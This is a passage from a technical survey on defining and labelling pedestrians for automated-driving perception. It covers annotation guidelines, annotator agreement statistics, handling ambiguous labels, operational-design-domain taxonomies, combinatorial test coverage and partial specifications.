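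Limited money and time explain much of the rest. Participants described annotators skipping edge cases to meet quotas, and manual checks being cut from 10% of the work to 5%. One estimated that repairing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. Another said, "Saved annotation days cost us months in model debugging." These figures are individual recollections, and the researchers chose participants for their expertise, so the study explains how guidelines go wrong but does not measure how often.

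In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues used the same interviews to list 18 types of annotation error. Six concern missing information, five concern wrong labels and boxes, and seven concern inconsistency. The researchers started with 64 codes and removed those that participants had mentioned three times or fewer, so the list covers frequent errors well but could omit a rare and dangerous one.

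Participants recommended testing a guideline on annotators before using it, sending unclear cases to experts, and recording which version of the rules each batch followed. One asked for structured templates so that teams would not have to write each project's guideline from scratch. *Mixed Signals* used a template, but its defaults contradicted each other, so templates need checking too.

### A format for annotation requirements

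*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, proposes such a format, made up of two documents. The customer and the annotation firm first agree on a negotiation card, which records the system's purpose and operating conditions, legal limits, classes and tools, quality checks, and who may change the rules. They then write individual requirements on a fixed pattern: when something appears in a given context, the annotator shall take a given action within a given constraint. Each requirement also has a reason, a test for whether annotators have met it, a visual example and a link back to the card.

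If a pedestrian's lower half is hidden, the requirement under DARS would be to draw a box around her full estimated extent, including the position of her feet on the ground, because path prediction needs to know where she is standing. Stating the reason helps developers see that the instruction may be out of date if they later replace the path predictor with one that doesn't need the feet.

The paper's main example is an emergency-braking system for cities. Its card defines a pedestrian as any live person on foot, including someone pushing a small vehicle such as a bicycle, and a rider as any person on such a vehicle. A wheelchair user is a rider with a "wheelchair" attribute, so that the prediction software can predict a lower speed. The card also requires that at least 10% of road users in the data be wheelchair users, 15% people on electric scooters and 5% children. In nuScenes, by contrast,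 wheelchair boxes make up about 0.2% of the boxes in the seven classes for people.

The card leaves many familiar hard cases open. Its definition lists walking, running and standing, which leaves out a man who has fallen in the road, and it does not settle how to classify a cyclist waiting at a red light with one foot down. The card requires annotators to flag ambiguous frames, which engineers from both firms discuss in a weekly call, so such cases can at least become new rules. Annotators must also find more than 99% of road users, and a quality team audits 10% of each week's delivery. If the auditors use the same guideline, however, they will catch annotators' mistakes but not a missing definition.

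Peng and colleagues evaluated DARS by checking which parts of the format could prevent each of the 18 error types from the interviews, and they found at least one for every type. Of the 44 underlying causes, the card addressed 29 and the individual requirements 18, with some overlap. The researchers conclude that many errors come from poor agreement about the task rather than careless labelling. That is plausible, but they designed the format and did the matching themselves, on paper, with a simplified example. Nobody has yet compared the labels that annotators produce with and without DARS. The project's industrial partners gave positive informal feedback, and the researchers plan to try DARS in working annotation projects.

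### Models that read the instructions

Software can also use a guideline. A vision-language model learns from images and their captions, mostly collected from the web, and can look for any object a user names. Developers can therefore give the model written definitions, much as they give written policies to text classifiers.

*Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on nuImages, a set of 93,000 labelled images from the makers of nuScenes. The models' class definitions, learned from the web, often differed from the guideline's. For example, nuImages annotators label a lorry's cab separately from its trailer, but a model drew one box around both. Annotators also include the rider in the box for a bicycle, while the model left the rider out. Both outputs fit ordinary English usage and count as errors only because the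 guideline defines the classes differently.

Madan and colleagues took synonyms from the annotators' instructions and added them to the class names, for example "cart" for things people push or pull. For one model, Detic, mean average precision rose from 14.40 to 14.92 out of 100. The gain is small, but the test used only synonyms, not the exclusions and special cases that make up much of a guideline.

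Examples helped more than synonyms did. The researchers ran a public competition in 2024 in which teams could adapt models with ten labelled examples of each class, and the winners beat the researchers' baseline by 23.3 points. Rare classes such as strollers and debris stayed difficult in the original experiments. A detector given five examples of each class scored 22.74 on the most common classes and 4.25 on the rarest. These models are several generations old, so the results don't show how well current ones follow a written guideline.

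Even a better reader would need a guideline that gives one answer. The *Mixed Signals* instructions have no "unsure" category for a model to use, although a model might detect the problem before labelling begins, when it would be easier to fix. Peng and colleagues expect that, as models produce more of the labels, annotators will mainly check them against the written requirements. If those requirements leave out wheelchair users, a model can follow them perfectly and the checker will have no rule to support an objection.

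## When annotators disagree about the right label

Even when a guideline has a rule for a case, two annotators who follow it can label the same person differently. Asking more people settles only some of these disputes, so a team has to find the cause before choosing a remedy.

### Mistakes, poor images and unsettled definitions

Sometimes annotators disagree because one of them made a mistake. Fernández Llorca and colleagues asked five annotators how each person in a set of street images was travelling. In one image, four labelled one person a pedestrian and another a cyclist, while the fifth swapped the two labels, probably after mixing up the boxes. Rechecking the labels or taking a majority vote corrects this kind of error.

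In other cases, the image doesn't show enough to determine the label. Schwirten and colleagues list the causes as distance, blur, low contrast, bad weather and objects that block the view. More annotators would see the same pixels, so their votes would add little. If no later image or lidar return settles the label, the team should record it as uncertain.

A definition may also fail to settle the label for a clear image, such as one of a cyclist waiting at a red light with one foot on the ground. Someone then has to choose a rule, and annotators have to relabel the images it affects.

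Asking annotators simpler questions can help show whether a disagreement comes from the image or the definition. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrians in KITTI, a driving dataset. For each box, eleven people answered whether it contained a real human, and eleven answered what the person was doing. If people disagree about whether they are looking at a human, the image is probably too poor. If they agree that a woman is sitting on a bicycle with one foot down but disagree about her class, the problem is the definition.

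The researchers also tried asking only whether the box contained a pedestrian. This method took the least work, about 38 seconds per box, but it introduced several hundred errors when judged against the study's most carefully checked labels. Quick corrections of this kind added more errors than they removed.

Strict rules don't prevent disputes when images are poor. Chan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets*, relabelled the vehicles in 1,449 KITTI images under written criteria and found that about 10% of the labels were still open to interpretation. One rule set a minimum box size of 15 by 15 pixels, and another allowed an error of 3 pixels. An 18 by 18 pixel box around a minimum-size vehicle satisfies both rules but covers 44% more area than the vehicle's true box. Another rule required at least 20% of the vehicle to be visible,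 but annotators can only estimate that percentage when the rest is hidden.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same answer. Five annotators form ten pairs. If four of them label a person "adult" and one answers "child", six of the ten pairs agree, so the agreement for that person is 0.6. The observed agreement, P, is the average over all the people in the sample.

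Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If nearly everyone in the images is an adult, two annotators who always answered "adult" without looking would agree every time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for any fixed number of annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is the agreement expected if annotators picked labels at random, in the proportions in which the labels occur. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fernández Llorca and colleagues calculated kappa from a sample of more than 5,000 people in six driving datasets, each labelled by all five annotators.

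| Attribute | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of transport | 95.0% | 68.8% | 0.84 |
| Sex | 76.3% | 37.6% | 0.62 |
| Skin tone | 73.5% | 48.1% | 0.49 |
| Age (child or adult) | 94.7% | 90.9% | 0.42 |

Annotators agreed about age almost as often as about means of transport, but the kappa for age is half as large. Over 90% of the people were adults, so most of the agreement about age concerned obvious adults. It provides little evidence that annotators would agree about children, which is what a planner that slows down for children needs. Annotators were instructed to choose "kid" only for people who were clearly distinguishable as children, whereas a safety engineer might prefer that they choose "kid" whenever they are unsure.

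The five annotators gave different answers about the age of 519 people. All five chose either child or adult in only 50 of these cases. In the others, at least one chose "unknown", an option that covered both unclear images and people near the boundary between the categories, so the counts don't separate the two causes.

Kappa has no agreed pass mark. Fleiss called values above 0.75 excellent and those below 0.40 poor, but Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider these cutoffs arbitrary. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide for people who annotate text, recommends reporting confidence intervals and the pattern of disagreements along with the coefficient. The figures in the table cover only people whose boxes contained at least 6,000 pixels, so they probably overstate agreement about smaller and more distant people.

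### A score for one object

Kappa describes a whole dataset. To decide what to do with a particular box, Schwirten and colleagues use an ambiguity score based on the answers to one question, "Is this a human being?" Annotators can answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". The score is

α = 1 − γ × 2 × |yes ÷ (yes + no) − ½|

where γ is the share of annotators who gave a definite answer. If nobody did, the score is 1.

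Suppose six annotators answer "yes", two "no" and two "cannot tell". Eight of the ten gave a definite answer, so γ is 0.8. Of those eight, 75% said "yes", which is 0.25 from an even split, and doubling this gives 0.5. The score is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The formula simplifies to 1 − |yes − no| ÷ (all answers), which also gives 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

The simpler form shows which combinations of answers get the same score. Seven "yes" and three "no" also give 0.6. So do four "yes" and six "cannot tell", although nobody in that case answered "no". Two "yes", six "no" and two "cannot tell" give 0.6 as well, and there the object probably isn't a person. The score also misses disputes about definitions. Everyone would agree that the cyclist at the red light is a human being, so she would score 0 even if annotators disagreed about whether she counts as a pedestrian.

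### What happens when a team removes the unclear cases

Schwirten and colleagues used EuroCity Persons, a dataset of street images from 31 European cities, to test the effect of ambiguous labels. The published labels don't record how annotators disagreed, so the team used a trained model to estimate the annotators' answers. The model comes from *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024), a study that collected 20 answers for each of 32,711 objects from online gamers, who earned in-game currency for the work.

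They then trained the same pedestrian detector twice, once on all the labelled people and once without those whose ambiguity score was 0.65 or more. Their main measure was the log-average miss rate, where lower is better. It summarizes the share of people the detector misses at confidence cut-offs that allow different numbers of false positives per image.

The detector trained without ambiguous people had the better miss-rate score, except on tests that included heavily occluded (mostly hidden) pedestrians. Its precision was higher because the other detector had learned from the ambiguous labels to draw boxes around things that were not people. Its recall was slightly lower, with the largest drop for people who were 40% to 80% hidden. Many ambiguous people were heavily occluded, so removing them took away examples the detector needed.

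The researchers also removed ambiguous people from the test set, which improved every measure for both detectors. This is unsurprising because cases that confuse annotators tend to be hard for detectors too. Schwirten and colleagues recommend inspecting highly ambiguous data before pruning it, and collecting more if the remaining data no longer represents conditions on the road.

That advice is risky when the score must meet a safety requirement, though it may suit a benchmark that compares detectors. Suppose a detector must reach a recall of 0.9 on a test set of 200 pedestrians, 20 of whom have high ambiguity scores. It finds 171 of the 180 clear ones and 8 of the other 20, so its recall is 179 ÷ 200, or 0.895, and it fails. If the team removes the 20 ambiguous pedestrians, recall becomes 171 ÷ 180, or 0.95, and it passes. The removed pedestrians may include a child standing between two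 parked cars, who could be in the road a second later.

A threshold of 0.65 also removes objects that most people recognise. If 13 of 20 annotators answer "yes" and seven answer "no", the score is 0.7, and the object is left out of the test.

Counting every ambiguous object as a person would be wrong, since some are litter bins. Driving data usually comes as a sequence, so annotators can often follow an object partly hidden behind a car until it comes into view, then label the earlier images. The team can report the detector's results separately for objects that stay unclear, so that readers can see how many there were.

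Chan and colleagues saw a similar effect with vehicles. In one version of their labels, the only change was to remove boxes that belonged to no visible vehicle or duplicated another box. This left about 13% fewer boxes in the test set, and all three detectors they tested scored higher. The researchers warn that the higher scores could falsely suggest better performance on the road. Their training results differ from those of Schwirten and colleagues. The best training labels included every vehicle the annotator could make out, however small or hidden. One annotator drew these labels, so they contain hard cases but no record of disagreement. Hard cases may therefore be useful for training if they are labelled correctly.

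### A ceiling made of contradictory labels

In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) asked how well a detector can score when the test labels contradict one another. They used LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes of everyday objects, because two annotators had independently labelled 5,000 of its images under the same guideline.

Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst treated one annotator's LVIS boxes as a detector's output. They gave every box a confidence of 0.99 and scored the boxes against the other annotator's with mean average precision (mAP), swapping the two roles at random. Over 1,000 random samples of 500 images each, the average was 65.1 out of 100, with a 95% interval from about 62.6 to 67.5. They call this range label convergence and regard it as the highest score a detector can reach on these labels. Co-DETR, one of the best detectors at the time, scored 66.8 on the same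 images, which is within that range, so a further gain on LVIS might only mean a closer fit to one annotator's habits.

Some of the contradictions are errors, such as objects that one annotator overlooked. Others come from different conventions. In one kitchen, one annotator boxed parts of a cupboard separately, while the other boxed it as a single piece.

The LVIS range doesn't apply to pedestrians in street images. It averages over 1,203 classes and over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so small differences in where annotators drew the edges lower it a great deal. A team would need to have part of its own test set labelled twice and calculate agreement at the threshold its requirement uses.

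The same reasoning applies to recall requirements. Suppose the requirement is a recall of 0.99 against one annotator's labels. That annotator marks 100 pedestrians, and a colleague with the same instructions marks only 94 of them. If the detector finds just the 94 undisputed pedestrians, nobody knows whether the other six are missed people or labelling errors. If it finds 99, it has matched at least five labels that the colleague left out, perhaps because it learned the first annotator's habits. The team has to settle the six disputed cases before either result can show whether the detector finds 99% of the pedestrians.

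A detector's agreement with an annotator can be higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, because the detector can be more accurate than they are. Suppose two annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81% of the objects and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A perfect detector would agree with either of them on 90%, but you still couldn't use these labels to show that it was 99% accurate.

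Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst add that a model can exceed the ceiling if most annotators share a convention that it can learn. Something like this happened in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024), a study of software that classifies recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Experts typically agree on 82% to 88% of such recordings, but the model exceeded this ceiling on a dataset that a single team had labelled. It had learned to reproduce that team's judgement, which other experts might not share.

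### Four ways to settle a dispute

Suppose eleven annotators look at a dark shape beside a parked van. Four answer "person", five "not a person" and two "cannot tell", which gives an ambiguity score of 0.91. A team can deal with the shape in four ways, which lead to different detector scores.

| Method | Resulting label | Effect on the score if the detector boxes the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not a person | False positive |
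| Expert ruling | The expert's choice | Depends on the ruling |
| Ignore region | None | No effect |
| Keeping the spread of answers | 36% person, 45% not a person, 18% cannot tell | Depends on how closely its probabilities match |

Voting is good at removing individual mistakes, but annotators can agree and still miss objects. In *BMD-45*, Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2026) had about five volunteers per image label vehicles in traffic camera images from Bengaluru. They chose the class with the most votes and broke ties at random. Fleiss' kappa for the classes was 0.86, which indicates strong agreement. Compared with expert labels, however, the combined labels had 78.4% true positives, 5.9% false positives and 15.7% false negatives. These figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all the boxes, which would mean that the volunteers found about 83% of the vehicles the experts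 had labelled. Kappa didn't reflect the missed vehicles because it measured agreement only on the classes of existing boxes. The volunteers also started from boxes drawn by a detector, which may have led them to miss the same vehicles.

An expert can take the purpose of the label into account, but may not rule the same way twice. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the person who had made the reference labels for a set of camera images, based on visibility, relabelled 232 of them three months later and changed the exact label in 54% of cases. Of the 161 images that received a visibility class both times, 94% moved by no more than one class and 89% stayed in the same broader group, good or poor. Expert rulings on a graded scale, such as how much of a pedestrian is visible, may therefore be more reliable with two or three broad levels than with many fine ones. If the team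 writes down each ruling as a rule, the expert doesn't have to decide the same question again from memory.

Ignore regions are parts of an image where the scoring program counts neither detections nor misses. KITTI's annotators marked "don't care" regions around objects they had left unlabelled. Unlike the void classes in nuScenes, these regions exclude objects by their position in the image. In a 2025 study of 1,497 KITTI images with 896 labelled pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues found 683 pedestrians whom the original annotators had overlooked. Leaving out the "don't care" regions reduced the number to 341. Also requiring a height of at least 40 pixels and a pedestrian probability of at least 0.8, based on the annotators' answers, reduced it to 42.

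A year later, the group relabelled all visible objects in KITTI and three other datasets. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose from 39,597 to 63,348 (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*). RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original labels, scored 78.5 mAP against them but only 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which detects objects by name, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it. The researchers suggest that RT-DETR-L had fitted the original labels, while some of Grounding DINO's apparent false positives were real objects without labels. Rankings were largely stable across the four datasets, but a team that chose its detector on KITTI alone would now choose a different one. It is hard to justify ignoring people within the car's stopping distance, though ignoring a crowd 200 m away is reasonable.

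The new labels also keep the spread of at least eleven answers per object. Three experts reviewed a sample to check whether the vote shares were meaningful. When they considered an object a clear member of a class, an average of 74% to 84% of its votes had gone to that class, depending on the dataset. For possible members, the average was 39% to 45%. The team can then measure how far a detector's probabilities are from the annotators' answers. If 60% of annotators choose pedestrian and 40% choose cyclist, and the detector assigns 0.95 and 0.05, the distance is 0.35. Average precision was unrelated to this distance, so a detector with high average precision can still be far too confident about disputed objects. Training detectors on the spread has so far brought only slight improvements.

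Collecting eleven answers per object in KITTI took about 18 seconds of work, or about 325 hours for all 63,348 objects, not counting any extra votes on ambiguous ones. Showing annotators a suggested class can also bias their answers. For kitchen objects in one of the other datasets, it raised that class's share of the votes by about 17 percentage points, though the researchers found no such effect in KITTI.

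*CoLT-Drive* (2026), a benchmark for choosing driving actions, keeps a set of acceptable answers instead of percentages. Three reviewers often disagreed about how strongly to respond to an obstacle or whether to steer around it. They discussed each case, added more cautious options where appropriate, and recorded every action they accepted. This works well for manoeuvres, since both slowing down and moving over may be safe, but less well for the shape beside the van, which either is or isn't a person.

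### When the minority may be right

A majority vote treats missing a pedestrian and reporting one who isn't there as equally bad. For the shape beside the van, four of eleven annotators answered "person", but the vote produces no pedestrian label. A detector trained on the voted labels learns to treat such shapes as background, and a test that uses those labels penalizes it for reporting a pedestrian. The same problem affects other labels with serious consequences, such as whether a text is harmful.

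A team can instead set the threshold according to the harm each error causes. Suppose it considers missing a person nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the share of annotators who vote "person" is a fair estimate of the probability that the shape is a person, treating it as one is the better choice whenever that share exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. With eleven annotators, two votes for "person" would be enough.

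However, the vote share is not always a fair estimate. In the 2026 study, KITTI objects that the experts judged not to belong to a class had still received an average of 25% of the votes for it. A threshold of 10% would therefore label many harmless objects as pedestrians, and a detector trained on those labels could make the car brake for shadows.

Storing each annotator's answer lets a team use different thresholds for different purposes. It could train on majority labels and have an expert review every object near the car's path that at least two annotators considered a person. If it had stored only the majority label, it would have to ask the annotators again.

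## Taxonomies of objects and operating conditions

A requirement for a pedestrian detector must specify both who counts as a pedestrian and the conditions in which the detector has to find them. Suppose the minimum recall is 0.9, and the test set contains 900 people photographed by day and 100 at night. A detector that finds 864 people by day and 45 at night has a recall of 0.909 and passes, although it misses more than half of the people at night.

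A taxonomy is an ordered list of categories, such as types of objects, roads, weather and light. A team can use it to set a separate minimum requirement for night, and a supplier and a car maker can use it to agree on what "night" means.

### Shared lists and file formats

The best-known early list of operating conditions is PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), from the British standards body BSI. It divides these conditions into scenery (things that stay in place), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements such as traffic. It defines some of the finer entries numerically, with night as less than 1 lux of ambient light, day as more than 2,000 lux, and heavy rain as 7.6 to 50 mm an hour.

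ISO 34503, the international standard that grew out of PAS 1883, is still in its first edition, *Road Vehicles* (2023). It keeps the three top-level groups and BSI's rule that a developer who lists a general category also claims everything under it. "Rain" therefore includes a cloudburst, and a system that can handle only light rain needs the narrower entry. A company that names a city as its operating zone claims everything inside it except what it explicitly excludes. ISO also requires developers to check how much of the operational design domain (ODD) their test scenarios cover. BSI (2025) has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a guide to applying the ISO standard, and the new version, *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), adds attributes for vulnerable road users.

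ASAM, a standards association for vehicle development, publishes file formats for this vocabulary. Its OpenODD format, released in April 2025, lets developers write an ODD as machine-readable rules that include or exclude conditions (ASAM, 2025). ASAM planned the format partly so that developers could measure how often a vehicle encounters each condition and how well it performs under that condition.

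OpenLABEL, which ASAM (2021) released in November 2021, covers labels on sensor data and tags on scenarios. ASAM created it because organisations described objects so differently that they could hardly share data. Even with a common file format, one annotator may enter "Person" where another enters "Pedestrian", as ASAM noted in the format's concept paper. A label can therefore link to an ontology, a list of categories with stated relations between them. ASAM intended another project, OpenXOntology, to supply the default ontology.

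Relations help with hard cases. An annotator can label a woman, a bicycle and the relation "pushes" as three separate entries. If the team later changes whether it counts people pushing bicycles as pedestrians, it can work out the new classes from the stored relations without relabelling any images. This works only if annotators use the same word for the relation, but OpenLABEL's concept paper allows free text there too.

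### Counting the conditions

The table refines the requirement "detect pedestrians" using BSI's 2020 lists for light, rain and road type. BSI has no entry for occlusion (how much of a person is hidden), so the four occlusion bands are an assumption.

| Factor | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, low ambient light, night | 3 |
| Rain | None, light, moderate, heavy, violent, cloudburst | 6 |
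| Road type | Motorway, radial road, distributor road, minor road, slip road, parking, shared space | 7 |
| Occlusion | Fully visible, up to 40% hidden, 40% to 80% hidden, over 80% hidden | 4 |

One refined requirement might be to detect at least 90% of pedestrians within 50 m who are up to 40% hidden, on minor roads, in low ambient light and light rain. There are 3 × 6 × 7 × 4 = 504 combinations of these conditions. ISO's list has an eighth road type, which would raise the total to 576.

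People walk on motorways after a breakdown, even though pedestrians are prohibited there, so the list should include motorways. Dropping them would remove 72 combinations, but it would assume that people walk only where they are allowed to. Uber's developers had made a similar assumption about where people cross.

Each combination also needs many images. With 200 different people in a combination, a measured recall of 0.9 has a margin of error of about 0.04. Testing all 504 combinations at this sample size would take 100,800 people, many of them in conditions that are rare or dangerous to film.

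Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of entries appears together in at least one test. A test at night, in heavy rain, on a minor road, with a person half hidden covers six pairs. Six rain levels and seven road types make 42 pairs, and each test covers only one of these pairs, so the team needs at least 42 tests. With a suitable arrangement, 42 tests are also enough to cover the pairs among all four factors. The team then needs 8,400 people instead of 100,800. Covering every group of three entries takes 168 tests.

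Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, applied the method at Bosch to a child crossing at an intersection. Their model had ten factors, including fog, road reflections and the person's contrast with the background. These gave 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 after the team assumed that wet and icy roads always reflect. A standard tool covered all 321 pairs of factor values with 21 tests and all groups of three with 73. The team's eight existing scenarios covered only 54.5% of the pairs.

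Gladisch and colleagues also picked tests at random to imitate collecting data without a plan. Twenty-one random tests missed about 28 pairs, and 50 still missed about three. Ordinary driving would probably miss more, because foggy nights are less common than clear ones but a random pick makes them equally likely.

### Failures that need three causes

Pairwise testing has a good record in conventional software, where most faults come from one input or an interaction between two. Neural networks may not follow that pattern. In the example above, rain, light and occlusion have 72 combinations. Forty-two tests can cover at most 42 of them, so at least 30 go untested, and one of those could be a mostly hidden person in violent rain at night.

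Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, found errors that depended on combinations of attributes. They described scenes in words, generated images from the descriptions, and checked how several classifiers labelled the images. Three-way coverage, in which every combination of values for any three attributes appears at least once, reduced 18,720 descriptions of minivans to 1,230. One classifier labelled 300 of 1,000 generated images of a small orange minivan, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, as snowploughs. Changing only one attribute of an ordinary minivan scene did not mislead it. Metzen and colleagues concluded that at least three factors were needed to explain most of the variation in the snowplough errors. The classifiers also mislabelled six to eight of 16 similar real photographs.

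The number of combinations grows much faster when a team includes camera faults. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) start from a requirement to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 m away, and attach it to a named set of conditions. They list camera faults in five groups, such as ageing, wear in use and the environment, and make a separate table of combinations for each. The tables have 252 rows in total (72, 36, 108, 12 and 24). Crossing them with one another would give about 80.6 million rows. Separate tables are practical, but no row combines a scratched lens (wear) with low light (environment). Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical rows to future work.

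### Listing the features of a pedestrian

The same approach can apply to the concept itself. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) proposed extracting a "universally accepted benchmark" for concepts such as "pedestrian". Developers could compare this benchmark with their dataset and trained model to find gaps.

In *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept, Pedestrian*, Barzamini et al. (2022) semi-automatically built a network of linked concepts that describes pedestrians at several levels of detail. They call it a partial specification, and they used several existing datasets of pedestrians and other people to evaluate its coverage. In one test, they found that a pedestrian dataset lacked wheelchairs. After they added wheelchairs and retrained a detector, it detected pedestrians more accurately.

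This shows that a written list can direct data collection to something useful. It doesn't show that the list is complete, because the test began with a feature that was already on it. "Universally accepted" is also hard to achieve, because European treaties, California and an English court disagree about whether people with wheels are pedestrians. A network can avoid that dispute by recording "uses a wheelchair" as a feature without classifying the person as a pedestrian or not.

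### From a hazard to a condition, and from a condition to missing data

Taxonomies can also connect a requirement on the whole vehicle to one on a trained model. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does this for lane keeping on a US highway. It starts with the requirement that the car stay within its safe area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. To meet this, the perception system's estimate of the car's sideways position may not be wrong by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive images. The lane detector therefore needs a recall of at least 0.910 and a precision of at least 0.995.

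They write the ODD as a tree and attach these figures to parts of it, which they call partial operational domains. A team might start with sunshine, add rain as another part, merge the two, and continue until the parts cover the ODD. If the team decides that an attribute, such as air temperature, doesn't affect the detector, it records this in the tree. A reviewer can then tell whether the team dismissed a condition or forgot it.

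A requirement's number can be traceable and still be wrong. Under the study's error model, accuracy must be at least 0.973. The study lowers the requirement to 0.889 to allow for safeguards elsewhere in the system, but doesn't calculate how much they contribute. Another requirement limits the mean squared error of the detected lanes to 0.66, apparently copying the 0.66 m limit on the error itself. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 m, so a detector could meet this requirement and still exceed the 0.66 m limit.

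In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, also from Bosch, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose using the ODD to look for missing training data. They describe each subgroup of images by variables such as time of day, weather and distance to the pedestrian, then compare its share of the training data with its share of the ODD. Where the shares differ, or where the detector performs badly, developers generate synthetic images for the subgroup, retrain and test again. They test larger combinations of factors only where safety depends on them.

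The proposal separates data gaps from confirmed weaknesses, which can look alike in a test report. Suppose the required recall is 0.9. If a test set contains ten people in fog and the detector finds eight, the team has a data gap, because a detector that meets the requirement would find eight or fewer about a quarter of the time. If it finds 800 out of 1,000, the team has a confirmed weakness.

However, comparing shares can miss the worst cases. If children running out at night appear in one image in 100,000 both on the road and in the training data, the shares match, but the detector has still been trained on almost no examples of them. Moustafa and colleagues present a concept without experiments, so nobody knows yet how well synthetic images would close the gaps.

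### What a list leaves out

A taxonomy contains only the causes of error that people thought to name. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) shows a detector's output on simulated scenes that differ only in the type and colour of a car and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers. With white trousers and a white car, the detector found the pedestrian but not the car. With a different type of white car, it found the car but not the pedestrian. Few engineers would have thought to include the type of a nearby car in a pedestrian requirement. Other causes, such as a particular geometric layout of a scene, are hard to put into words, a problem Metzen and colleagues call a language bottleneck. Software can learn some of these conditions from the detector's errors, but people have to interpret what it has learned.

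The entries are also as vague as the concept they are meant to define. ISO defines "vulnerable road user", which covers pedestrians, cyclists and people with disabilities, but has no entry for "pedestrian". BSI gives figures for light, but a city street at midnight with 10 lux from its lamps is either "night" or "low ambient light", depending on whether the lamps count as ambient. "Drivable area" in ISO's standard means the area where the automated vehicle may operate, and BSI's 2020 list includes "flooded roadways" among its surface conditions, so an engineer who copied "drivable area" into a perception requirement could end up calling a flooded street drivable. Defining each entry more closely takes more words, and eventually someone has to decide which images a word applies to.

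Most lists of object classes end with a class for everything else, and the software in the Tempe crash had an "other" class too. Good average recall for such a class can hide a serious failure. Suppose "other road users" in a test set consists of 60 people on electric scooters, 30 wheelchair users and 10 people lying in the road. A detector that finds everyone except eight of the people lying in the road has a recall of 0.92 for the class but only 0.2 for people lying down.

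These are good reasons not to treat a completed list as proof of safety, but even a partial list lets outsiders check the work. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* describes a way to do this with existing datasets, including BDD100K. Pretrained models tag each image with properties that people chose in advance, and a search then finds the combinations on which a vision model does worst. The method includes a correction for tagging errors.

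A reviewer can sometimes check a claim about test coverage with arithmetic alone. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, lists the factors its tests vary, including six kinds of pedestrian and five crossing angles. It reports that 25 scenarios cover every pair of factor values for one of its requirements. Six kinds and five angles already make 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one of them, so either the team excluded some pairs or the coverage is incomplete.

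## Partial specifications and human performance as a reference

A team can use a taxonomy to plan tests on wheelchair users at night, but the taxonomy doesn't specify what the detector should output for any particular image. Salay and Czarnecki suggest writing rules that specify this for as many images as possible and leaving the rest to training. They call this set of rules a partial specification. The rules are written in a formal language, and every pair of input and output must satisfy them.

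The general form has a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. If F is the perception function and I is an input, then:

for every I: if I meets the precondition, then I and F(I) together meet the postcondition

Suppose the precondition is that lidar has measured the distance to an object, and the postcondition is that the reported distance is within 1 m of that measurement. If lidar measures 30 m, any output from 29 to 31 m satisfies the specification. The specification is partial because it allows more than one output for the same input, whereas a complete one would allow exactly one. Even a partial specification must allow at least one output for each input, or no software could comply.

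### Rules that include and rules that exclude

Two kinds of condition apply to a classifier that answers yes or no:

- sufficient condition C: if I meets C, then F(I) = yes
- necessary condition C: if F(I) = yes, then I meets C

Under Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition, anything that stands upright and has a head, a torso, both arms and both legs, all joined in the right way, is a pedestrian. A man in a wheelchair doesn't meet this condition, but that doesn't make him an exception, because a pedestrian need not meet a sufficient condition. A shop mannequin is an exception because it meets the condition and isn't a person. A man standing on an electric scooter is also an exception if the team counts him as a rider rather than a pedestrian.

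Salay and Czarnecki's necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.44 m) tall. A litter bin also meets it, which is fine because a necessary condition doesn't have to exclude every other object. A street performer on tall stilts is an exception, a pedestrian who doesn't meet it. They claim only that their necessary and sufficient conditions are highly likely to hold. The trained model still has to classify everything that meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one.

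Other rules concern changes to the input. An invariant is a change that should leave the output the same, and an equivariant is a change that should alter the output in a matching way:

- invariant: F(g(I)) = F(I)
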